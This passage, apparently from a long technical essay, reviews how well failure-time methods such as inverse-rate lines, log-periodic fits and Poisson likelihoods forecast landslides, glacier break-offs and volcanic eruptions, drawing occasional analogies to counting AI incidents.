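The model gives a physical reason for the straight line and explains how an acceleration can end harmlessly. Unfortunately, sliding that ends in failure and sliding that stabilises look alike until late. Helmstetter and colleagues fitted the speeds at Vajont and obtained values of m of 1.35, 1.24, 1.00 and 0.99 at the four markers. When Sornette and colleagues fitted the distance moved instead, all four values fell below 1, which in the model indicates a stable slope. La Clapière, also fitted on distance, had a value of 0.98, higher than three of the four Vajont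 values from the same kind of fit.

Sornette and colleagues trust the speeds more, because the distance moved shows a runaway clearly only at the very end. But the speeds were not much help in advance either. Most estimates of m were above 1 until about two weeks before the collapse. Then they dropped below 1, and at three markers they rose back above 1 only when the fit covered the whole record. A forecaster relying on the model could have switched from predicting that Vajont would fail to predicting that it would not, with two weeks left.

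Fitting the model to known failures provides little evidence about this problem. *Frictional timescales and the impact of climate change-driven extreme weather* (2026) applies the same type of friction law to 19 rain-triggered landslides in north-eastern India. The fitted model reproduces every failure date exactly because the researchers adjusted its parameters to match those dates. It also classifies all 19 slopes as unstable, but the sample included only slopes that had collapsed.

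A new crack separated La Clapière's north-western block from the mountain above in 1985 and 1986, and others followed. Sornette and colleagues suggest that the slope may have been unstable at first, heading for a runaway until the acceleration broke it up and created new sliding surfaces. Faillettaz and colleagues later built a model of many blocks joined by breakable springs, which shows how that could happen. The whole mass runs away together if the springs weaken slowly compared with the sliding, but breaks into pieces that slide separately if they weaken quickly. On this account, La Clapière stopped meeting the single-rupture assumption when it broke up, and the forecast date no longer applied because it was for the slope moving as one mass.

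### Preonzo, 2012

The slope above Preonzo in southern Switzerland threatened factories and a road. Five extensometers, which measure how far a crack has opened, recorded its movement for ten years, and a rain gauge was added in 2008. The slope moved in steps, many of them after heavy rain, and collapsed on 15 May 2012.

Lei and Sornette (2024), in *Endo-exo framework for a unifying classification of episodic landslide movements*, examined what can be learned from the recovery after each step. They treat the slope as many rock masses, each of which can set its neighbours moving. Let n be the average number of neighbours that one moving mass sets off, much like the number of further breaks per break in a fibre bundle. A disturbance dies out after a few rounds if n is well below 1, but when n is close to 1 it continues for many rounds and the slope takes much longer to settle.

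The records contained 104 peaks in speed, 41 of which had a smooth enough decline afterward to measure. Speed fell in proportion to 1/(time since the peak)^p, with p clustering around 0.59 and 1.52. The theory allows for both groups with one adjustable parameter. Many rain-driven peaks were in the slower group, near 0.59, which suggests that the slope was close to n = 1. But the slope kept recovering from these peaks for years, so slow recovery is a sign that a slope is sensitive but can't be used to predict when it will fail.

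Lei and Sornette needed two power laws to fit the final acceleration, one equivalent to α = 1.53 for the earlier part and one equivalent to α = 3.04 for the last stretch. The change came about a week before the collapse. Extending a straight line through the latest inverse speeds would therefore have given about half the time really left on the first curve and about twice the time left on the second. Four days before the collapse, the result would have been a forecast of about eight days.

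After days of rain, the local crisis team evacuated the factories on 6 May. The rain stopped on 8 May, the slope slowed, and people went back. The team evacuated them again on 12 May, three days before the collapse. Lei and Sornette note that their theory predicts such a quiet spell when n is above 1, but the end of the rain seems enough to explain it.

Daily speeds at Preonzo have a power-law tail, and its exponent also changed, falling from 1.92 to 1.76 over the last one to two months. A speed ten times higher went from being about 83 times rarer to about 58 times rarer. Lei and Sornette compare this with the fall in b-value before some large earthquakes and suggest monitoring it. The change is modest, though, and comes from a single slope.

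The forecast was less precise over a longer timescale. Loew and colleagues found that the slope's behaviour changed in 2006, according to a second AGU post (2016). An inverse-speed line starting that year points roughly to 2012, which might have helped with planning but was too imprecise for timing an evacuation.

### Veslemannen, 2014–2019

Veslemannen was a small, steep part of the Mannen mountainside in western Norway. In 2014, a new radar showed that it was moving fast. That October, *Mount Mannen in Norway* (Petley, 2014) described a large rockslide there as imminent, but it came five years later.

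*Movements, failure and climatic control of the Veslemannen rockslide, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Czekirda and colleagues, 2021) gives the full account. The Norwegian Water Resources and Energy Directorate, which monitored the slope, raised the hazard level to red 16 times, and each time people in the danger zone had to leave. Only the last alert ended in the collapse, on 5 September 2019, when 54,000 cubic metres of rock fell. *Veslemannen in Norway* (Petley, 2019) reports that 11 residents had to move out.

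The accelerations followed the seasons. Rain pushed the speed to a peak within 2 to 12 hours, but the same amount of rain had far more effect in autumn than in spring. Kristensen and colleagues think that a frozen layer near the surface kept water away from the sliding zone until late summer. In late October the surface froze again and the movement almost stopped. The directorate used the inverse-speed method rather uncritically during the first evacuation in 2014, but after a few of these cycles it found the method of little practical value.

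Still, the slope was clearly becoming less stable from 2017. Its upper part moved about 0.8 metres a year until 2016, then 1.9 metres in 2017 and 9 metres in 2018. *4.5 years of monitoring the very active Veslemannen rockslide, Romsdalen, Western Norway* (Kristensen, Majala and Blikra, 2019), written before the collapse, lists one red alert a year from 2014 to 2016, two in 2017 and six in 2018, which leaves five of the 16 for 2019. An attempt in 2017 to bring the slope down by pumping water into its upper part sped it up but didn't cause a large failure.

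The alerts of 2014 to 2018 closely resemble an AI incident tally. Their yearly count rose, but no one could tell from the count alone which alert would be the last. The rise did precede a collapse, but there are far too few yearly counts to estimate its date.

Veslemannen began to speed up on 23 August 2019 without any rain. Kristensen and colleagues later drew inverse-speed lines for three points on the slope. Lines based on data from 23 August to the end of 4 September predicted the collapse 12 to 42 hours too late. Then 19 millimetres of rain fell and the speed jumped. Lines based on the first 15 hours of 5 September predicted a collapse at about four that afternoon, five hours too early. The researchers believe the slope was about to fail anyway and the rain brought the failure forward a little.

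The method probably worked better at this stage because the slope had started to move as one body. For years its upper part had moved six to eight times faster than its foot, where stronger rock held the rest back. On the last day both moved at almost the same speed. Until then it was unclear which part of the slope would fall. Early estimates of its volume were 120,000 to 180,000 cubic metres, two to three times what came down.

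### Choosing where the fit begins

The two sets of lines at Veslemannen differ by 17 to 46 hours, depending on the point, because they cover different periods. Kristensen and colleagues chose those periods after the collapse, but a forecaster has to choose while the slope is still moving. That choice can affect the forecast more than the quality of the instruments does.

In the worked example from the first section, the inverse rate falls from 0.10 on day 0 to 0.04 on day 6, and the line reaches zero on day 10. If six quiet days came before day 0, with the inverse rate steady at 0.10, a straight line fitted to all the readings, taken every other day, would reach zero between days 16 and 17. Starting the fit later avoids this error but leaves only a few noisy readings.

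Johannes Leinauer and colleagues wanted a method that did not leave this choice to the analyst. Their 2023 study grew out of work on the Hochvogel, an Alpine summit with a large open crack, where people wanted to know when the rock would collapse. In *When is a rock slope going to fail?* Leinauer explains that nobody can forecast the date of a collapse until a sustained acceleration begins. The team wanted to have a method ready when it did.

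In *Towards prospective failure time forecasting of slope failures*, Leinauer, Weber and colleagues (2022) describe a program that forecasts when a slope will fail. They developed it on a rock block at Grabengufer in Switzerland, whose sensor kept sending data until the minute before the block fell. They then added every record they could find with a known failure time and at least one reading a day. The program smooths the readings over several time windows and calculates inverse speeds for each. It compares the latest inverse speeds with the spread of earlier ones, and when they are low enough, it marks the start of an acceleration. It fits straight lines and forecasts failure dates only after that point, and it updates the dates with every new reading.

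Each window gives its own failure date, and the spread between these dates measures the uncertainty. The spread is wide just after the acceleration starts and narrows towards the failure. Leinauer and colleagues regard this convergence as the most important thing to look for. How well the method performs depends mainly on how often the instruments take readings and how noisy those readings are, and much less on the type of rock.

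This is a fairer test than fitting a line after the event, since the program uses only the data available at each moment. But every slope in the test fell, so it doesn't show how the program would perform on one like La Clapière. *Online accelerating precursor identification and dynamic probabilistic prediction for rock slope failures* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2025) uses Bayesian methods for the same two tasks, finding the start of the acceleration and giving a probability with the date.

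Some forecasts have been issued before the slope failed. Rose and Hungr's *Forecasting Potential Slope Failure in Open Pit Mines* reports that the inverse-speed method predicted three large mine failures, of 1 to 18 million cubic metres, between two weeks and three months ahead. Such forecasts require someone to be monitoring the slope. On 26 August 2026, a landslide and ice avalanche near the border between China and Nepal set off a debris flow that travelled tens of kilometres. *Spatiotemporal Landslide Runout Reconstruction from Sparse Observations with LAPIS-SHRED* (2026) notes that satellite data showed the slope accelerating beforehand, but analysts discovered this only afterwards.

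### Alarm thresholds

Most operators raise the hazard level when the slope exceeds one of the speeds they set in advance, rather than waiting for a predicted failure date. At Preonzo the extensometers had thresholds of 3 millimetres a day, 5 millimetres a day and 5 millimetres an hour. At Veslemannen the directorate set different thresholds for different parts of the slope.

A threshold requires no starting point, fitted curve or assumption about α, and it responds at once if the slope suddenly speeds up. To order an evacuation, an official needs to know that the danger is high now, and a forecast date that moves by a day or two with each reading is little help. The fitted date becomes useful later, when people ask how long they must stay away or whether another train can pass before the slope fails. In the last days at Veslemannen, trains passed only while the police, the driver and the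 directorate were on a conference call, and the railway closed on the afternoon of 4 September.

Simplicity leads to false alarms. At Veslemannen, 15 of the 16 red alerts were false alarms if every red alert without a collapse counts as one. The directorate rejects that count because a red alert meant that the hazard was high, not that a collapse was predicted. Kristensen and colleagues argue that some unnecessary evacuations are better than a missed one, and credit constant contact with the residents for keeping the system acceptable.

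The directorate also changed the thresholds at least once a year, usually raising them, as the slope reached speeds that had once seemed critical without collapsing. This was reasonable, but it meant judging which speeds were safe from the past behaviour of a slope that was getting weaker. The number of evacuations still rose, even with the higher thresholds.

### Load or weakening?

Rain, thaw and reservoir water can all speed up a slope temporarily. Comparing the slope's speed at different times under a similar load can show whether the slope itself has weakened. At Vajont, the water was 237 metres deep in June 1963 and the slope moved 0.4 centimetres a day. On 9 October, the water was 235 metres deep and parts of the slope moved up to 20 centimetres a day, fifty times as fast. A surge of AI incidents after a product launch needs the same comparison, between periods of similar use.

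The comparison can reveal weakening but cannot show that a collapse will follow. In 1987, La Clapière moved three times as fast as in earlier years with comparable rain and river flow, yet it did not collapse. An acceleration without rain is not conclusive either. Several accelerations at Veslemannen in 2018 and 2019, before the final one, began when rock broke away from the foot of the slope in dry weather. Each time, the whole mass lurched forward and then gradually slowed.

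## Glaciers: Weisshorn, Marmolada and Blatten

Rain and snowmelt spoiled many of the forecasts on rock slopes. Cold hanging glaciers, which sit high on steep faces, largely avoid this problem because they are frozen to the rock, with no water beneath them. Snow thickens such a glacier year after year until a slab breaks off, and then the glacier grows back. It is one body under a slowly growing load, and it tends to fail at about the same shape each time, so the inverse-rate method should work better on these glaciers than on most hillsides.

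### The Weisshorn glacier

The hanging glacier on the Weisshorn, in the Swiss canton of Valais, lies about 2,500 metres above the village of Randa and broke off five times between 1973 and 2005. *Instabilités glaciaires et prédiction* (Faillettaz and Funk, 2013) credits the surveyor A. Flotron with noticing in 1973 that the ice accelerates along a power law before it falls, and reports that this allowed Flotron to forecast the fall to within a week. But Flotron's published curve put the failure on day 322 of the measurements, 16 days later than the actual fall on day 306, and only a third of the expected volume came down.

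By early 2005 about half a million cubic metres of ice again looked ready to fall. Glaciologists from ETH Zurich set up a surveying instrument across the valley. In clear weather it measured the positions of seven reflectors on the ice every two hours, to within about a centimetre. They also buried a geophone near the upper crevasse to record icequakes, the small tremors from cracking ice. About 120,000 cubic metres fell on 24 March and 400,000 on 31 March.

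Faillettaz, Sornette and Funk (2010), in *Icequakes coupled with surface displacements for predicting glacier break-off*, counted 1,731 icequakes in about 25 days. The rate was roughly constant until 15 days before the first break-off, fell slightly over the next ten days, and then rose sharply. A week before the break-off, the inverse rate was therefore rising slightly, which would have suggested that the glacier was becoming more stable.

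The icequake rate rose and fell with small jerks in the ice's movement (r² = 0.65) but was not correlated with its overall acceleration. A count of events and a measurement of movement can therefore show different trends even on the same glacier, and for AI incidents there is only the count.

Before rock samples break, large cracks usually become relatively more common. On the Weisshorn, the power law for icequake energy became steeper in the last days, which on its own would mean relatively fewer large events, but some icequakes were larger than expected from the steeper law. The waiting times between icequakes at first followed a power law, which suggests that the icequakes were connected in time. In the last five days, they looked like the waits between unrelated events. Faillettaz and colleagues think that separate clusters of damage were by then cracking at random all over the ice. If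 they are right, small events can look independent when the whole body is closest to failure.

All this evidence comes from one glacier, and the recorder's battery failed on 21 March, three days before the first break-off. The researchers had not yet tested how often the same signals appear without a break-off, and they list that test as a necessary next step.

### Log-periodic oscillation

The reflectors showed that the ice did not accelerate smoothly. It ran a few centimetres ahead of the fitted curve, then a few centimetres behind, and these swings came faster and faster as the break-off approached. The plain curve for the distance moved, s, is

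s = s₀ + u · t + a · (t_f − t)^m

Here s₀ is a constant, u is the steady speed of the stable ice upstream, and a and m describe the acceleration. On the Weisshorn m lay between −0.24 and −0.30, which corresponds to an α of about 1.8 in Voight's relation. To describe the swings, glaciologists multiply the last term by

1 + C · sin[2π · ln(t_f − t) / ln λ + D]

C sets the size of the swings, D shifts them in time, and the third new number, λ, sets their spacing. A sine wave repeats whenever the quantity inside it changes by 2π, which happens here whenever ln(t_f − t) changes by ln λ, so a new swing begins each time the remaining time shrinks by a factor of λ. If λ is 2 and the ice will fail on day 32, the same point in the swing recurs on days 0, 16, 24, 28, 30 and 31, when 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 days are left. The swings are called "log-periodic" because they are evenly spaced in the logarithm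 of the remaining time.

The rhythm gives a second way to find the failure date. If peaks occur on days 0, 16 and 24, the gaps are 16 and 8 days. The next gaps should be 4, 2, 1 and so on, which add up to 8 days and put the failure on day 32. Saito's three-point formula from the first section gives the same date, 256/8 = 32, because it also relies on the remaining time shrinking by a constant factor.

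A plain power law doesn't include the swings, so they can distort its forecast. Pralong, Birrer and colleagues (2005) explain in *On the predictability of ice avalanches* that the latest readings have the most influence on the fitted date. The forecast is too early if those readings lie ahead of the trend and too late if they lie behind it.

Nobody is sure what causes the swings. Sornette's *Predictability of catastrophic events* also reports them in the acoustic emissions of a pressure tank for the Ariane rocket. One explanation is that, in a set of parallel cracks, the longest take stress off their shorter neighbours, which stop growing. The same process then repeats among the cracks that are still growing. If about half stop in each round, the process repeats with a ratio of 2. This is close to the measured values of λ, which were 1.93 on the Weisshorn and 1.94 on the Mönch, a glacier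 in the Bernese Alps where the ice is not frozen to its bed.

### The cost of three extra parameters

The plain curve has five adjustable numbers and the log-periodic curve has eight. The log-periodic curve will therefore always fit at least as well, so a closer fit proves little. The records are also short. Between a month and a week before failure, the remaining time halves only about twice, which leaves two swings for estimating the three extra numbers. Slow drift in the instruments could produce similar swings. The standard way to measure λ also requires the failure date, so it works only after the failure.

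Some evidence suggests the swings are real. The stable ice beside the Weisshorn slab did not oscillate, and three reflectors on the Mönch swung in step. But Pralong and colleagues found no log-periodic swings in their 2001 measurements on the Eiger, though daily changes in sliding may have hidden them.

The failure dates calculated from the three reflectors on the Mönch can also be compared, which is a better check than closeness of fit. The reflectors stood on the same unstable mass in 2003, so the dates should match.

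| Reflector | Plain power law | Log-periodic curve |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | day 121 | day 109 |
| 2 | day 136 | day 107 |
| 3 | day 142 | day 108 |

The extra term reduces the spread of the forecasts from three weeks to two days. But nobody knows exactly when this mass fell, because smaller falls had already carried off some of the equipment. The forecasts agreed with each other, which is weaker evidence than agreement with a known date.

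On the Weisshorn, the glaciologists removed the 2005 readings one by one, starting with the latest, and refitted both curves each time. The dates forecast by the log-periodic curve varied less than those from the other curve. The test was retrospective, and the forecast date jumped once the data included readings from after the first break-off, because the remaining ice was by then a different body.

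Pralong and colleagues conclude that accurate forecasts are possible only about a week ahead. Earlier than that, the range of plausible collapse dates is wide and starts almost on the day of the forecast, so a forecaster cannot use the fit to rule out an imminent collapse and may announce one that is still far off. The researchers report having run into this problem themselves.

### A live forecast at the Grandes Jorasses

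Forecasts of ice break-offs have succeeded at a few hanging glaciers. Margreth (2017) reports that 100,000 cubic metres of ice fell from the Eiger on 20 August 1990, three days after the predicted date. *Time forecast of a break-off event from a hanging glacier* (Faillettaz, Funk and Vagliasindi, 2016) describes the best-documented case, the Whymper glacier on the Grandes Jorasses, on the Italian side of the Mont Blanc massif.

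A crevasse opened across the glacier in 2008, when the ice had regained the shape it had before its last big fall in 1998. Continuous surveying began in 2010. From 12 August to 16 September 2014 the researchers fitted the log-periodic curve every day. In the published fits they held λ at 2, close to its value on earlier glaciers, which left one fewer extra parameter to fit. They then calculated that the ice would reach 0.5 metres a day on 23 September and 1 metre a day on 29 September. They chose those speeds because earlier slabs had broken at about 0.5 to 1.2 metres a day. The authorities closed the area below, and the ice fell in two pieces, one on each of those dates.

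The match is impressive, but it depends heavily on the two speeds, which the researchers call an arbitrary choice. The fitted curve became infinite on 3 October. Refitting with data up to the final fall moved that date to 10 October, eleven days after the last of the ice had gone. Faillettaz and colleagues treat the infinite date as an upper limit because ice breaks at a finite speed. They could choose sensible speeds because glaciologists had watched similar glaciers break before. They give the warning time as ten days in one part of their paper and two weeks in another. The last daily fit came one week before the first fall and 13 days before the second.

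The method also needs very precise data. When the researchers added random errors of up to 5 centimetres to the readings from one reflector, the uncertainty in its failure date rose from about 6 days to 34. Even with the original readings, they could not tell whether the ice would fall in one piece or two. Because the instruments meant to record icequakes failed, the researchers could not check the Weisshorn results.

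### Lei and Sornette's unified model

In 2025 Lei and Sornette, whose analysis of Preonzo appears in the previous section, proposed the log-periodic curve as a single failure model for landslides, rockbursts (sudden failures of rock in mines and tunnels), glaciers and volcanoes. They summarise the work in *LPPLS* (short for "log-periodic power law singularity"). They fitted the curve to 109 past failures from seven continents and report that it did significantly better than the plain power law on several measures. The data include earthquake counts as well as ground movement and gas emissions, so the model also covers counts of events.

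None of these fits was made before the failure, and Lei and Sornette leave live forecasting to future work. All 109 records end in a catastrophe, so they can't be used to estimate a false-alarm rate, and a formula with more adjustable parameters may well fit slopes like La Clapière too. The *Axial Seamount Eruption Forecasting Experiment* (2025) covers forecasting at an undersea volcano. *Primary creep encodes time to failure across laboratory and natural systems* (2026) looks for the failure time much earlier, in the first stage of creep, when deformation is still slowing.

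### Marmolada and Allalin

On 3 July 2022, during unusual heat, part of the glacier on Marmolada in the Italian Dolomites broke away and killed eleven people. Nobody had forecast the collapse. Glaciologists surveyed the glacier's extent and thickness from time to time, but no instrument tracked the speed of the part that fell, so there is no record of whether the ice sped up beforehand.

More instruments might not have made the Marmolada collapse predictable, because meltwater probably played a large part, and water makes glaciers much harder to forecast. The 2015 review *Avalanching glacier instabilities* classifies dangerous glaciers by the temperature of their beds. Forecasts are possible if the bed is frozen. If it is partly thawed, meltwater can weaken the glacier's bond to its bed without any clear, easily detected precursor, and the only option is to monitor how the temperature changes.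 Steep glacier tongues on fully thawed beds do accelerate, but the acceleration usually ends harmlessly.

The Allalin glacier in Valais is of the last kind. Its tongue broke off in August 1965 and killed 88 workers at the Mattmark dam site. Later measurements showed that the glacier speeds up in late summer and autumn every two or three years, as water lubricates its bed or lifts the ice off it. Faillettaz and Funk consider such an active phase necessary but not sufficient for a collapse. The tongue next broke off in 1999. If active phases came every two or three years throughout those 34 years, there were between 11 and 17 of them, so an alarm at every acceleration would have been wrong more than nine times out of ten. Rain caused similar false alarms at Veslemannen.

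### Blatten, 2025

The Birch Glacier lay below a mountain called the Kleines Nesthorn and above the village of Blatten in the Swiss Lötschental. Rock had been falling from the mountain onto the ice for years. The debris slowed melting and pushed the glacier forward, so in a decade its area grew by about 44 percent and its tongue advanced by about 110 metres.

On 19 May 2025 the authorities ordered about 300 residents to leave. Large rock failures in late May then dropped around 4 million cubic metres onto the glacier. The ice accelerated for several days, and on the afternoon of 28 May the whole glacier collapsed, destroying most of the village and killing one person. The Watchers' *Rapid glacier movement and landslides at Birch Glacier force evacuation* (2025) gave an early official estimate of 3 million cubic metres. Carrel (2026), of the monitoring company Geoprevent, puts the total at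 9 million, about three-quarters of it rock according to later surveys.

The authorities seem to have ordered the evacuation because of observed movement. Carrel explains that instruments were already monitoring the glacier and also revealed the coming collapse of the mountain above it. Geoprevent then installed a radar, and reports in *Monitoring Kleines Nesthorn, Lötschental* that the first results showed unusually high speeds on the lower part of the mountain and at the front of the glacier. The authorities published the radar data to explain why they had moved people out. They can hardly have relied on a failure date fitted to the glacier's final acceleration, because residents left nine days before the collapse and that acceleration lasted only several days.

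Such a date would have been unreliable anyway, because the mountain and the glacier were separate bodies and the mountain's failure loaded the glacier. In an AFP report carried by TerraDaily, Christophe Lambiel of the University of Lausanne called the collapse a cascading event because several processes were involved. An inverse-rate line drawn for the glacier in mid-May could not have included rock that had not yet fallen. A count of incidents from one AI system would likewise miss trouble that started in another system the first depended on.

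Forecasters at Blatten also had no past collapse from which to take a critical speed, whereas those at the Grandes Jorasses did. ETH Zurich's *What ETH researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier* (2025) calls a collapse of this magnitude unprecedented in the Swiss Alps. The evacuation worked without a predicted date because the authorities could keep people away for as long as the mountain was moving. *What glacier researchers know about the collapse of the Birch Glacier*, from WSL, the Swiss institute for snow and landscape research, compares the outcome with Kolka in the Russian Caucasus, where a glacier collapse in 2002 buried a village and killed 125 people.

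## Volcanoes: forecasting from earthquake counts

Surveyors can measure how fast a slope or glacier is moving at almost any moment. Volcanologists more often count the small earthquakes that occur as rising magma cracks the surrounding rock. AI incident data are also counts, which vary by chance from month to month even if the underlying rate is steady and every event is recorded. Good speed measurements largely avoid this problem.

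### How chance moves the forecast date

If events occur independently, the number in a month follows a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of its average. A month that averages 100 events will usually have between 90 and 110. A month that averages 3 will have one or none about 20 percent of the time and five or more about 18 percent of the time. Taking the inverse amplifies this variation when counts are small. The inverse rate hardly changes between 100 events and 101, but it halves between one event and two, and it is undefined for a month with no events.

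Suppose a monitor records 3, 4, 6 and 12 events in four successive months. The inverses are 1/3, 1/4, 1/6 and 1/12, which lie on a straight line that reaches zero at month 5. The table shows how the forecast moves if one month's count changes by one or two events.

| Events in months 1 to 4 | Failure date from a straight line | Failure date from a Poisson fit |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4, 6, 12 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
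| 5, 4, 6, 12 | 6.5 | 5.4 |
| 2, 4, 6, 12 | 4.4 | 4.8 |
| 1, 4, 6, 12 | 3.8 | 4.7 |
| 3, 4, 6, 14 | 4.9 | 4.8 |

Removing two events from the first month moves the forecast failure to month 3.8, before the fourth count arrives, while adding two to the last month barely changes the forecast. The straight line depends most on the oldest and smallest count, because ordinary least-squares regression treats all four inverses as equally reliable.

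These errors also raise the average inverse rate. When months average 3 events, the average inverse is about 0.43 instead of 0.33, even excluding months with no events. When they average 12, it is 0.092 instead of 0.083. Chance therefore raises the early part of the line more than the late part, which makes the line too steep and the forecast too early.

Andrew Bell's group tested for this bias in *Forecasting volcanic eruptions and other material failure phenomena*. They simulated 1,000 earthquake sequences that followed Voight's relation exactly, with α = 2.25 and a failure on day 1,000. Many simulated days had no earthquakes, so the group divided each record into ten equal periods, as earlier volcano studies had done, and made forecasts on days 750, 850 and 950. The inverse-rate forecasts varied widely and were too early on average on all three days. The group also tried the method on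 the earthquakes before Mount Etna's eruption of September 1989, and it routinely gave dates that had already passed.

The group attributes this to the regression, not to Voight's relation. Their alternative, a generalised linear model, fits a curve directly to the counts and allows for Poisson scatter. It removed nearly all the bias in the simulations. On Etna its forecasts were still too early, but much closer than the regression's.

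### The Poisson likelihood

A further improvement is to use the time of every earthquake instead of grouping them into periods. Ignatieva, Bell and Worton (2018), in *Point process models for quasi-periodic volcanic earthquakes*, write the rate as

r(t) = k / (t_f − t)^p, with p = 1/(α − 1)

where k sets the overall level. For α = 2, p is 1 and this is the ideal inverse-rate line. The fit looks for the values of k, p and t_f that make the recorded earthquakes most probable. In a tiny slice of time, the probability of an earthquake is the rate multiplied by the length of the slice. The probability that a longer stretch stays quiet is e^(−m), where m is the number of earthquakes expected in it. Multiplying these probabilities over the whole record and taking the logarithm gives, apart from a constant,

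ln L = Σ ln r(t_i) − ∫ r(t) dt

where t_i are the times of the earthquakes. The first term is large if the curve is high when earthquakes happened. The second subtracts the total number that the curve predicts, so a curve can't score well simply by being high everywhere. For any trial failure date, the best k makes the predicted total equal the actual total, and the spacing of the events then decides between dates.

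The last column of the table above shows the same principle applied to monthly counts. Changing the first count by two moves the forecast date by less than half a month, because a count of 1 or 5 is not unusual when the curve predicts 3.

### Errors that remain with the right curve

Bell, Naylor and Main (2013), in *The limits of predictability of volcanic eruptions from accelerating rates of earthquakes*, asked how good forecasts could be if a volcano followed the law exactly. They simulated 500 earthquake sequences, each leading to an eruption on day 500. In the example they plot, the rate rises from about one earthquake every five days at the start to about three a day when 25 days remain. The table gives the range that contained the middle 90 percent of forecasts.

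| Method | Forecast on day 425 | Forecast on day 475 | Forecast on day 495 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line through inverse rates | 417–607 | 439–563 | 445–551 |
| Generalised linear model | 468–555 | 485–509 | 487–495 |
| Maximum likelihood, exponent known | 471–555 | 492–512 | 499–502 |
| Maximum likelihood, exponent unknown | 435–684 | 482–554 | 497–505 |

Five days before the eruption, straight-line fits still gave dates from seven weeks in the past to eight weeks in the future. Maximum likelihood did far better by then, but with 25 days left and the exponent unknown, one forecast in twenty was more than 18 days early and another one in twenty was more than 54 days late. On day 425, with 75 days left, one in twenty put the eruption within ten days. Bell, Naylor and Main conclude that large uncertainty and false alarms are inherent in the mathematics of the law. Real sequences also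 deviated systematically from the ideal curve, which made the errors larger, especially close to the eruption.

All of this assumes that the curve has a failure date. An exponential curve has none, and the two kinds of curve are hard to tell apart with few events. Bell, Greenhough and colleagues (2011), in *Challenges for forecasting based on accelerating rates of earthquakes at volcanoes*, simulated both and checked how often a standard statistical criterion picked the right one. It was right 70 percent of the time with 20 events, 90 percent with 100 and 99 percent with 1,000, compared with 50 percent for guessing. They also set the failure date to its true value before fitting the curves, but a forecaster wouldn't know that date.

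They also considered a volcano that erupts 20 days before its earthquake rate would have become infinite. This could happen if the rock only has to weaken enough to let magma through. In that case the exponential curve fitted slightly better, although a power law had produced the data.

The curve with a failure date fitted better than the exponential for only one of the five real volcanic sequences, Etna in 1989. The exponential fitted better for Mauna Loa in 1984 and for two magma intrusions at Kīlauea, in 1981 and 1982. The earthquakes before Kīlauea's 1983 eruption were too scattered for either curve.

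### When events are not independent

Poisson scatter is the right assumption only if one event does not affect the timing of the next. Earthquakes that trigger others come in clusters, which make the total less reliable than its size suggests. Some volcanic earthquakes are instead more evenly spaced than random timing would typically produce. Before the explosion of Tungurahua in Ecuador on 14 July 2013, a seismometer recorded just over 1,000 small earthquakes with this pattern in about 30 hours. Ignatieva and colleagues found in simulations that more regular events give more precise forecasts.

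Tungurahua also shows how detection can fail as the rate rises. The average interval between earthquakes fell from over ten minutes to under 30 seconds. In the last 200 minutes the signals overlapped, so the analysts probably missed some earthquakes, and close to the eruption they missed a large proportion. Ignatieva and colleagues tried four models of the intervals. The one that fitted the record best did so because of the missing events, and a different one gave better forecasts. A team that logs AI incidents by hand could also miss more of them in a busy month, and its count would then level off while the true rate was climbing.

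### Unrest without eruption

Most volcano studies, like slope studies, start from known failures, so they can't show how often the same pattern occurs without a failure following. Ignatieva and colleagues openly chose a sequence already known to follow the law, which is reasonable for their aim of comparing statistical models.

Averaging can also make precursors look more regular than they are. *Earthquakes are not enough warning for some volcanic eruptions* (2013) contrasts earlier findings about average earthquake activity at Kīlauea with evidence that rising numbers of earthquakes may not give enough warning. Suppose a single burst of earthquakes precedes each of twenty eruptions, and the bursts come at different times but more often in the final weeks. The average of the twenty records will rise smoothly towards the eruption, although no single record does.

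Estimating how often volcanic unrest ends in an eruption requires a sample of unrest, not of eruptions. *Global volcanic unrest in the 21st century* (Phillipson, Sobradelo and Gottsmann, 2013) collected reports from 228 volcanoes between January 2000 and July 2011. It defined unrest as a departure from a volcano's normal behaviour that gives cause for concern, such as earthquakes, ground movement or gas. About 47 percent of the unrest led to an eruption. The share was 78 percent at shield volcanoes, which have broad, gentle slopes, and about half at large calderas and at stratovolcanoes, which are steep cones. Unrest that came in pulses, with quiet days in between, usually ended without an eruption.

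The true share of unrest that leads to an eruption may be lower than 47 percent, because observers are less likely to report unrest that does not. It could also be higher, because the study counted a volcano as non-eruptive if it had not erupted by July 2011, and some may have erupted later. Rabaul in Papua New Guinea, for example, showed unrest from 1983 to 1985 and erupted about ten years later. Phillipson and colleagues also note that scientists respond to unrest by installing more instruments, which then record more unrest even if the volcano has not changed. Greater scrutiny after an AI incident could raise the incident count in the same way.

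False alarms can be expensive. In 1976 the authorities on Guadeloupe evacuated more than 70,000 people for four months. The volcano produced some steam-driven explosions and then calmed down, and nobody died. The crisis cost about 300 million dollars at the time, 90 percent of it for the evacuation and economic recovery. Phillipson and colleagues cite a later judgement that the evacuation would have saved many of the evacuees' lives if a major eruption had followed.

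*Predictability of Volcano Eruption* tests simple alarms based on the daily earthquake rate at Piton de la Fournaise, on the island of Réunion, using the record from 1988 to 2001. The alarms do not rely on a fitted eruption date. One setting would have caught 65 percent of the eruptions with alarms in force for 20 percent of the time. Alarms placed at random over the same share of the time would have caught about 20 percent, so the earthquake count was clearly informative, but more than 90 percent of the alarms were false. Because the researchers tried many settings on the same eruptions, a live system would probably have done somewhat worse.

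### Kīlauea and Axial Seamount

Forecasts made in advance have worked best where a volcano repeats the same kind of eruption every few days or weeks. Kīlauea began a long series of lava fountains in December 2024. Before each one the summit swells, and tiltmeters measure the slight change in the slope of the ground. On 28 February 2025 the Hawaiian Volcano Observatory predicted that the next fountain would start between 4 and 6 March, and it started on 4 March. Big Island Video News' *Another Eruptive Episode At Kīlauea Summit Forecast By Scientists* (2026) reports that the observatory stopped forecasting before episode 55, in October 2026, because the swelling had become irregular, and resumed once the swelling was steady again.

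Axial Seamount, an undersea volcano about 500 kilometres off Oregon, is a harder test because years pass between eruptions. It erupted in 1998, 2011 and 2015. It endangers nobody, so scientists can publish forecasts without causing an evacuation. Chadwick and Nooner (2025) explain in *Blog to chronicle eruption forecasts at Axial Seamount* that, in their forecasts, they assumed the volcano would erupt when the seafloor had swollen back to about its previous peak. Some of the earlier forecast dates are in *Axial Seamount* (Chadwick, Nooner and colleagues, 2021) and *Axial Seamount is forecast to erupt sometime in 2025*.

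| Forecast made | Predicted eruption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Seven months before the 2015 eruption | Within a one-year window | Erupted in April 2015 |
| January 2021 | 2022 to 2026 | Researchers later changed the window |
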